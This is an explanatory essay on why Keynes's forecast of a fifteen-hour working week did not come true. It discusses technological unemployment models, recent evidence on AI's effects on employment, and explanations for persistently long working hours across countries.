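New work or shorter hours can close the gap. The American Marxist Lewis Corey, in *The Decline of American Capitalism*, held that technological unemployment becomes permanent only if production grows too slowly or hours do not fall as productivity rises. Keynes proposed a similar remedy, for different reasons, in a wartime memorandum, *The Long-Term Problem of Full Employment* (1943). He expected three phases after the war. For perhaps five years, the demand for investment would exceed what people wanted to save. For another five or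 ten, a steady programme of public investment could keep the two in balance. A "golden age" would follow, in which the country had run out of worthwhile things to build and would have to encourage consumption and take part of the surplus as leisure, shorter hours and holidays, which he called "a wonderfully good way of getting rid of money".

The memorandum is not strictly an answer to technological unemployment, because the surplus it describes is unwanted saving. But in it Keynes treats shorter hours as a way to keep everyone employed, whereas in the essay he recommends them mainly for people who would be unhappy without work.

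In the example above, the 950 people with jobs do 45,600 hours of work a week if each works 48 hours. Sharing the same work among all 1,000 would give each person 45.6 hours and leave nobody unemployed. If shorter hours had to make up a gap of half a per cent every year, the working week would fall from 48 hours to about 29 in a century. To reach fifteen hours in the same time, the gap would have to be more than twice as wide.

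Readers easily confuse the unemployment Keynes described with the leisure he forecast, because saving labour can lead to either. He saw the unemployment as a problem of 1930 and expected the leisure by about 2030, for people who already had enough. Küsters and Schneider find that later economists often conflate the two, and that some say Keynes predicted technological unemployment for the future. In a recent example, *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) opens by placing his warning among the recurring forecasts that machines would make human labour redundant. Keynes expected the need for labour to shrink, but he saw that as the solution to the economic problem and unemployment as a temporary difficulty along the way.

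### Do new uses for labour keep appearing?

Economists disagreed about whether technological unemployment was temporary. In 1929 an American committee that Herbert Hoover had chaired argued in its report *Recent Economic Changes* that it was, because human wants are "almost insatiable". T. E. Gregory made a similar argument in 1930 in the *Economic Journal*, which Keynes edited.

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, provide a model in which both of Keynes's rates appear. Making anything requires a range of tasks. A shirt, for instance, needs design, spinning, weaving, accounting and selling. Acemoglu and Restrepo line the tasks up from N − 1 to N, with those at which people have the greatest advantage over machines at the top. Machines do every task up to a threshold I, and people do the rest. Automation raises I, and the invention of new tasks for people raises N.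 In the simplest version:

labour's share of income = N − I

total wages = income × labour's share

Suppose that N is 1, I is 0.4 and income is 100, so wages are 60. If automation raises I to 0.45, labour's share falls to 0.55, and total wages fall unless income rises by more than 9 per cent. A machine only slightly cheaper than the worker it replaces will not raise income by that much, which is why Acemoglu and Restrepo reject the idea that higher productivity always increases the demand for labour. If new tasks then raise N to 1.05, labour's share returns to 0.6.

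Acemoglu and Restrepo apply the model to American industries since the Second World War. According to NBER's *New Insights on Past and Present Impacts of Automation*, new tasks fully offset displacement between 1947 and 1987, and total wages per head of population grew by 2.5 per cent a year. Growth slowed to 1.33 per cent a year between 1987 and 2017, and almost stopped after 2000. Wages per head would double in 28 years at the earlier rate and in more than fifty at the later one. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slowdown to faster displacement, fewer new tasks and weaker productivity growth.

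However, they infer changes in tasks indirectly, from movements in labour's share of income that other factors in their model do not explain. They then check the results against separate measures of automation and new work. Direct counts of new job titles are less consistent. Esposito and Zhang cite an estimate by David Autor and colleagues that about 60 per cent of American employment in 2018 was in job titles that did not exist in 1940, which is strong evidence for Say's view over the long run. But for the 1990s, Autor's data put 11.4 per cent of work in titles new that decade, while an earlier study by Jeffrey Lin put the share at 4.4 per cent. Because estimates for a past decade differ this much, researchers can hardly be sure that the supply of new work is shrinking.

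The model also concerns total wages, which can fall because fewer people work or because each earns less. American unemployment was lower in 2017 than in 1987, so if new tasks were created too slowly in those thirty years, the shortfall mostly affected workers' pay. Keynes's definition covers only unemployment and would not have included this effect.

### If machines can also do the new tasks

Keynes, Say and Davis all assumed that people would do the new work. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, drops that assumption. He imagines an economy in which computers can do any work, given enough computing power, and computing power keeps growing. He distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy, which has to expand if output is to keep growing, from supplementary work, such as hospitality, which does not. Machines eventually take on all the bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people,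 but people alone may still do some of the supplementary work.

People still have jobs in this economy, but their pay has a ceiling:

wage ≤ price of computing power × computing power needed to do the worker's job

No employer would pay a worker more than it would cost to have a machine do the job. Total income grows with computing power while this ceiling on wages stays fixed, so labour's share of income tends to zero. For example, if replacing every worker would take 100 units of computing power and the machines already supply 9,900, wages can make up at most 1 per cent of income. Restrepo also argues that total wages would be no lower than before such machines existed, because workers could always set up their own economy without the machines. He concedes that this may fail if workers need land or energy that the machines also use.

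Surprisingly, machines that can do everything cause no unemployment in this result, because Restrepo assumes competitive markets in which pay adjusts until everyone has work, much as Hansen argued in 1932. With a legal minimum wage above the ceiling, or if people refused to work for so little, the same technology would leave many of them jobless. Even with flexible wages, the transition could be harsh. Where a lack of better software holds automation back, pay for a skill can drop suddenly once machines can do the last task that needed it. In the long run, nearly all income goes to the owners of computing power, so living standards depend on who owns it or how governments share out the proceeds.

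### AI and employment up to late 2026

AI systems have moved quickly towards the ability that Restrepo assumes. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for its Claude Fable 5.2 model. A freelance project with a written brief is easier to hand over than a whole job, so the index measures potential rather than actual displacement.

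The effects on employment are much smaller so far, and they fall mainly on the young. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, to compare occupations more and less exposed to AI. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 16 per cent relative to the others. In the August 2026 revision, with data to June, the gap is 19 per cent. The gap comes mostly from reduced hiring rather than dismissals, and from occupations where AI replaces tasks rather than assisting with them. Older workers show no comparable gap, and the paper finds no sign of job losses across the whole economy.

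They present these as descriptive findings, not proof that AI is the cause. The gap narrows when they allow for education, some of the trends began before generative AI, and national surveys show a weaker pattern. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) notes that Chandar himself found no systematic difference between exposed and other occupations in the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly household survey.

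In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used the same survey to compare graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August 2026, the months when most new graduates look for work, with graduates in the four previous summers, older graduates and young people without degrees. They found no significant rise in unemployment. Counting graduates who wanted a job but were not searching added nearly two percentage points to the unemployment rate but did not change the conclusion.

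Both results can be right, because fewer young people may be getting jobs in programming or customer service while more of them find work elsewhere. Employment in exposed occupations would then fall without unemployment rising. In Keynes's terms, new uses for labour would be absorbing the displaced workers, though perhaps in worse jobs. French evidence is consistent with this. In *Generative AI* (Banque de France, October 2026), Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but that total employment at firms using AI intensively did not differ significantly from that at other firms. In freelance markets, demand for writing and translation dropped sharply after the release of ChatGPT, while demand for machine-learning programming rose by 24 per cent, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

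Esposito and Zhang explain that the balance between lost and new jobs is hard to judge at this stage because payroll statistics record lost jobs promptly but new kinds of work late. Much of the new work appears in firms that do not exist yet. Between 1982 and 1998, as computers spread, new American firms added an average of 2.78 million jobs a year, while existing firms had a net loss of nearly a million. Anyone who looked only at existing firms would have concluded that there was technological unemployment. In their model, a sudden improvement in AI cuts paid hours by 4.6 per cent at once, but the same improvement spread over seven years cuts them by only a quarter of a per cent, and the loss disappears after about seven years.

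In the actual data up to the first quarter of 2026, they find no link between an industry's exposure to AI and either its job losses or its job creation. Their model predicts this for a technology that firms adopt gradually, but they acknowledge that the figures would look the same if AI had no effect on employment. The figures also don't cover the more capable systems released later that year.

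## Incomes grew as forecast, so why did the working week not shrink to fifteen hours?

### Output and hours since 1930

American output per person was 7.9 times as high in 2025 as in 1930, and 7.1 times as high as in 1929, before the slump. These multiples come from dividing the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Real gross domestic product (chain-type quantity index)* by its *Population* series. At the pace of the past decade, output per person in 2030 will be about 8.6 times its 1930 level, just above Keynes's range. Britain's output per person has grown more slowly. Crafts puts it at 5.15 times the 1931 level in 2011, and extending his series with the World Bank's *Constant GDP per capita for the United Kingdom* gives about 5.8 times by 2024.

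Incomes grew this much even though neither of Keynes's conditions, on war and population, was met. The Second World War began in 1939, and there are now 2.8 times as many Americans as in 1930. If efficiency had grown by 1 per cent a year and total capital by 2 per cent, as in his illustrations, American income per head would have risen only about 3.7-fold in a century, given the actual population growth. Technology and investment must have contributed far more than he assumed.

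Friedman (2015), in *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance*, gives the American working week as 69 hours in 1830, 47 in 1930 and just under 39 in 1970. After that it stopped falling, and in 2012 it was still 38.5 hours. Friedman considers Keynes's forecast roughly consistent with the hundred years before it, but it was much bolder than that. If the decline of 1830 to 1930 had repeated itself in percentage terms, the week in 2030 would be:

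47 × (47 ÷ 69) ≈ 32 hours

If the week had shrunk by another 22 hours, rather than another 32 per cent, it would have been 25 hours long. To reach fifteen hours, it had to shrink at three times its earlier percentage rate.

The halt in the working week's decline in the 1970s accounts for less than half of Keynes's error. If the week had gone on shrinking as it did between 1930 and 1970, it would still be about 29 hours in 2030. That is nine or ten hours below the recent level, but fourteen hours above Keynes's fifteen. Something that changed in the 1970s can therefore explain only nine or ten hours of the error.

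Hours have fallen further in some other countries. JILPT's *Average annual hours actually worked per person in employment* (2026), a table from a Japanese labour research institute, reproduces the OECD's figures, which include part-time workers:

| Country | 1995 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,886 | 1,796 | −5% |
| United Kingdom | 1,586 | 1,512 | −5% |
| France | 1,579 | 1,491 | −6% |
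| Sweden | 1,482 | 1,431 | −3% |
| Germany | 1,529 | 1,331 | −13% |
| Japan | 1,884 | 1,617 | −14% |

Countries measure working hours differently, so the changes over time are more reliable than the levels. A fifteen-hour week is 780 hours a year. If working hours kept falling at the pace seen since 1995, Germans would reach that level in about 2136 and Americans in about five hundred years.

### Growth that missed the typical family

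Friedman's explanation is that most Americans never received the income Keynes forecast. Median family income, the income of the family in the middle of the distribution, grew by 2.8 per cent a year after inflation between 1947 and 1973, but by only 0.3 per cent a year between 1973 and 2012. In 2013 dollars, the average hourly wage of non-supervisory workers rose from $12.27 to $21.23 in the first period, then fell to $20.13 by 2013. If an hour's work buys no more than it did forty years earlier, workers have no extra pay to exchange for shorter hours. The timing also fits, since family income growth slowed just when the working week stopped shrinking.

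More recent estimates are similar. In *Why Are We Still Working This Hard?*, an essay on a personal blog, Stella (2026) calculates that an hour of work in American business produces two and a half times as much as in 1973, while an hour of ordinary pay buys 19 per cent more. The calculation leaves out housing costs, and including them would probably lower the second figure. About a fifth of the gap went to owners of capital and two-fifths to better-paid workers. Stella could not separate the causes of the rest.

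Friedman's series ends in 2012, when median income was still more than 8 per cent below its 2007 peak, and this makes growth look weaker. Measured to 2007, growth after 1973 was 0.6 per cent a year. Family incomes then recovered strongly in the second half of the 2010s, yet Americans worked 1,831 hours in 2015 and 1,823 in 2019. Four years may be too short for people to change their habits, but hours showed no sign of returning to their old trend.

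The years before 1973 fit this explanation less well. Family incomes were growing fast enough to multiply almost sixteenfold in a century, but the working week was shrinking by only about half a per cent a year. Even with the broadly shared growth that Friedman thinks Keynes had in mind, Americans were not on course for a fifteen-hour week.

### Why better-paid people may not work less

A pay rise has two opposite effects on working hours. Someone who works 40 hours a week at £20 an hour earns £800. If her pay doubles, she can earn the same £800 in 20 hours, so she can take more time off without losing income (the income effect). But each hour off now costs her £40 instead of £20, which is a reason to take less time off (the substitution effect). If she settles on 30 hours, she has ten more hours of leisure a week and £1,200 to spend.

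Keynes's forecasts imply a strong income effect. For incomes to rise four- to eightfold while the working week fell from 48 hours to fifteen, people would have had to cut their hours by 22 to 27 per cent each time output per hour doubled. Crafts's figures for British men suggest a cut of about 10 per cent per doubling between 1931 and 2011, if the share of people at work stayed the same. The income effect outweighed the substitution effect, but by much less than Keynes's forecasts required.

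*Revisiting Keynes* offers several reasons. Becker and Rayo argue that people judge their consumption against their own past and against their peers, so the pleasure of a higher income fades and they want more. Frank emphasises comparison with others. A family that wants a house near a good school has to outbid other families. If they all work longer to pay for one, prices rise and nobody gets a better school. They might all prefer shorter hours, but if only one family cuts its hours, it loses the house.

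Richard Freeman, a labour economist, argues that where pay differs widely between grades, an extra hour is worth more than the hourly wage because it may win a promotion. He also thinks many people like their work. Friedman agrees that work has become less unpleasant, since farmers and farm labourers made up nearly half of American workers in 1870 and make up about 1 per cent now. But he notes that people were leaving farms and dangerous factories long before the 1970s, while the working week was still shrinking.

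Joseph Stiglitz argues that preferences depend on experience. People learn to enjoy leisure by having it and goods by buying them, so two countries that start out much alike can come to use their economic gains differently, one mostly for holidays and the other for larger cars. This would help to explain why Europeans work fewer hours than Americans, although the argument would fit almost any lasting difference in hours.

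Some of the extra output may have brought no extra benefit. Luzzati, Proctor and D'Alessandro (2026), in *Stop Premature Obsolescence*, suggest that shorter product lives have offset much of the gain in productivity. If a washing machine lasts seven years instead of fourteen, factories have to make twice as many for the same amount of washing. The paper models what would happen if goods lasted longer, but does not measure how many hours of work short-lived goods have added since 1930.

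### Values, laws and bargaining

In *How Much Is Enough?* (2012), Robert Skidelsky and his son Edward, a philosopher, argue that Keynes was wrong to expect abundance to satisfy the love of gain. They regard insatiable wanting as an old human tendency that capitalism inflames, partly through advertising. They propose a basic income, a tax on spending and limits on advertising. Their account helps explain the fourteen hours by which Keynes's forecast went beyond the old trend, because it does not depend on anything that happened in the 1970s. But Germany is also a capitalist country full of advertising, and its hours have fallen more than twice as fast as America's since 1995.

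Baker (2026), an American economist, sees working hours as a matter of policy in *Big Insight for the AI Will Take All the Jobs Gang*. He writes that other rich countries shortened the working year through overtime rules and compulsory paid leave, while business interests blocked similar laws in the United States. To answer the fear that AI will eliminate most jobs, he gives an example in which 150 million Americans each work 1,800 hours a year, a total of 270 billion hours, and productivity rises by a third. He says the same output would then take 180 billion hours, or 1,200 per worker, but the correct figures are 202.5 billion and 1,350, which is close to the present German level. Weekly pay would hold steady only if hourly pay also rose by a third. Ordinary American pay has lagged far behind productivity since 1973, so a shorter week depends on wage bargaining as well as a law about hours.

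International data give Baker's view some support. In *Global Working Hours* (2025), Gethin and Saez used labour force surveys from 160 countries and found that hours per adult are only weakly related to national income. People of prime working age work shorter hours in countries with high taxes on labour, but this relationship disappears after controlling for working-time rules and the share of workers in formal jobs. In *How Much Does the World Work?* (2026), an article for the IMF, they add that people in richer countries work less largely because more teenagers are at school and more old people have pensions. They conclude that shorter hours reflect policy choices.

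World Inequality Database (2025) estimates that annual working hours worldwide have fallen by about a third since 1800, and gives unions and working-class parties a critical role in the decline. According to *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a 2005 comparison of Europe and the United States attributed most of the difference in hours to labour regulation. Unions in declining European industries had campaigned for such regulation on the principle "work less, work all", a form of the work-sharing that Keynes recommended.

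None of this proves that laws cause short hours, because voters who already value free time may elect governments that protect it. But a law, unlike an individual's choice, can shorten the week for all the families bidding for the same house, so that none of them falls behind.

### Leisure that comes late in life

Crafts argues that much of the leisure did arrive, but in retirement. He takes a man aged 20 and estimates how many hours of paid work lie ahead of him, using the death rates and retirement habits of the time:

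hours of paid work = (years left to live − years of retirement) × hours worked per year

1931: (47.1 − 4.66) × 2,500 = 106,100

2011: (59.4 − 16.37) × 1,840 = 79,175

Excluding eight hours of sleep a day, the man's time for leisure and home production rose by 58 per cent, from 169,152 hours to 267,959. His working life stayed at about 43 years, but his expected retirement grew by nearly twelve years, mostly because people live longer. Retirement accounts for 69 per cent of the gain. Longer holidays, up from 2.2 weeks a year to 5.8, account for over half of the rest.

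Crafts then estimates what increase in lifetime free time Keynes might have forecast. He combines a fifteen-hour week with retirement at 65 and the life expectancy that experts of the 1930s foresaw, and gets an increase of 53 per cent, less than the actual 58. The result depends on the assumption about longevity. With the lifespan and retirement age of 2011, a fifteen-hour week would have raised lifetime free time by about 85 per cent. British men have as much free time over their lives as Keynes might have expected because they live longer than he could have known, although the working week remains far above fifteen hours.

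Some of the gain is not leisure, because British men now do more cooking, cleaning and child care. Crafts estimates that their lifetime home production rose from about 12,000 hours to 44,000, and that leisure alone rose by 42 per cent. He has no direct evidence of how much housework men did in 1931, and different assumptions about it put the rise in leisure between 37 and 48 per cent. He thinks Keynes would have expected about 56 per cent.

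These estimates cover only men. Crafts cites American figures for both men and women aged 25 to 54. Between 1930 and 1970, men's paid work fell from 44.7 to 40.1 hours a week while their home production doubled to 12, so their total work rose slightly, from 50.5 to 52.1 hours. Women did more paid work and less work at home, and their total fell from 56.0 to 54.8 hours. Americans of prime working age therefore gained almost no weekly leisure over this period, even though the paid working week was still shrinking.

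Long retirements may also keep the working week long, because people have to save for them. Life expectancy at 65 for British men rose from 11.4 to 18.3 years, so a man who retires at that age now needs about 1.6 times the savings for the same standard of living. The Skidelskys object to putting so much leisure at the end of life, when people may be less able to enjoy it. Crafts answers that Britons over 65 report higher life satisfaction than people between 20 and 65. That is good evidence that they enjoy retirement, but it does not show that they would have turned down a shorter working week at 40.

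### Where the explanations conflict

Low pay is probably not the main reason hours stayed long. If it were, the best paid should work least. In 1974 highly educated British men did about 37 hours of paid work a week and the least educated about 41½, but by 2014 the order had reversed, with 39 hours for the highly educated and 37 for the least. The averages may include men without jobs, which would lower the 2014 figure for the least educated if they are more often unemployed. But the highly educated were also working longer than similar men had in 1974, although they had gained most from economic growth.

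This supports Freeman's explanation and suggests that Friedman's is incomplete, but the two are compatible. Rising inequality may have left ordinary workers with too little extra pay to afford to work less, while increasing the rewards for those who work longest. Although he does more paid work, a British man with a degree can expect about 42,000 more hours of leisure over his lifetime than a man with no qualifications, mainly because he lives seven years longer.

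Explanations based on inequality are harder to apply to Europe. Friedman notes that incomes have become less equal in almost all rich countries, yet German hours fell by 13 per cent after 1995. Swedish incomes are among the most equal in the rich world, but Swedes worked slightly more in 2024 than in 1985. Policy and bargaining fit these differences better, although part of the German decline comes from the spread of part-time work.

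Lottery winners can help separate the effect of wealth on work from the effect of wages, because a prize makes people richer without changing their hourly pay. In 2017 David Cesarini and colleagues found that Swedish winners cut their earnings by only about 1 per cent of the prize each year. Greater wealth therefore does reduce work, but only modestly.

Changes in the law provide another test. France reduced its standard week from 39 hours to 35 around 2000. Later governments made overtime easier, so the French had the chance to return to their old hours, but annual hours fell from 1,579 in 1995 to 1,519 in 2005 and were 1,491 in 2024. This suggests that people get used to shorter hours once they have them, as Stiglitz argues. Crafts's point about saving remains to be tested. If he is right, people who learn that they will have to retire later should cut their weekly hours, because they have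 fewer years of retirement to save for.

Policy and bargaining seem the best explanation for the differences in working hours between countries since the 1970s, and stagnant pay seems to explain much of why hours stopped falling in the United States. Neither explains why no rich country is near a fifteen-hour week. The modest income effect and people's habit of comparing themselves with others are more convincing explanations for that.

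### Whether rich countries have met absolute needs

Whether rich countries have solved Keynes's economic problem depends on absolute needs, not on the length of the working week. In 1912 the Austrian writer Josef Popper-Lynkeus calculated that everyone's basic needs could be met if people worked 35 hours a week for twelve years. That averages less than ten hours a week over a 43-year working life, and output per hour has multiplied since. *The labour and resource use requirements of a good life for all* (2024) points out that most forecasts of a very short week extrapolate average productivity rather than count the labour required to meet people's needs. It also argues that Britain's increased leisure depends on labour in other countries, so British working hours alone understate the work behind British living standards.

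Rich countries can produce enough to feed and house everyone, but they do not ensure that everyone is fed and housed. Friedman reports that 20 to 25 million Americans received food stamps, a public benefit for buying food, before the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, and that the number had nearly doubled by the time he wrote.

People's needs have also grown. Nearly half of American households had a telephone in 1930, when people could still manage without one. Friedman argues that once almost everyone has a telephone, a person without one is cut off, and that the car became a necessity in the same way in cities built around it. Both cases support Fitoussi's point that absolute needs change as society does. By the standards of 1930, most people in rich countries met their absolute needs long ago, but the cost of taking part in ordinary life has risen along with their incomes.
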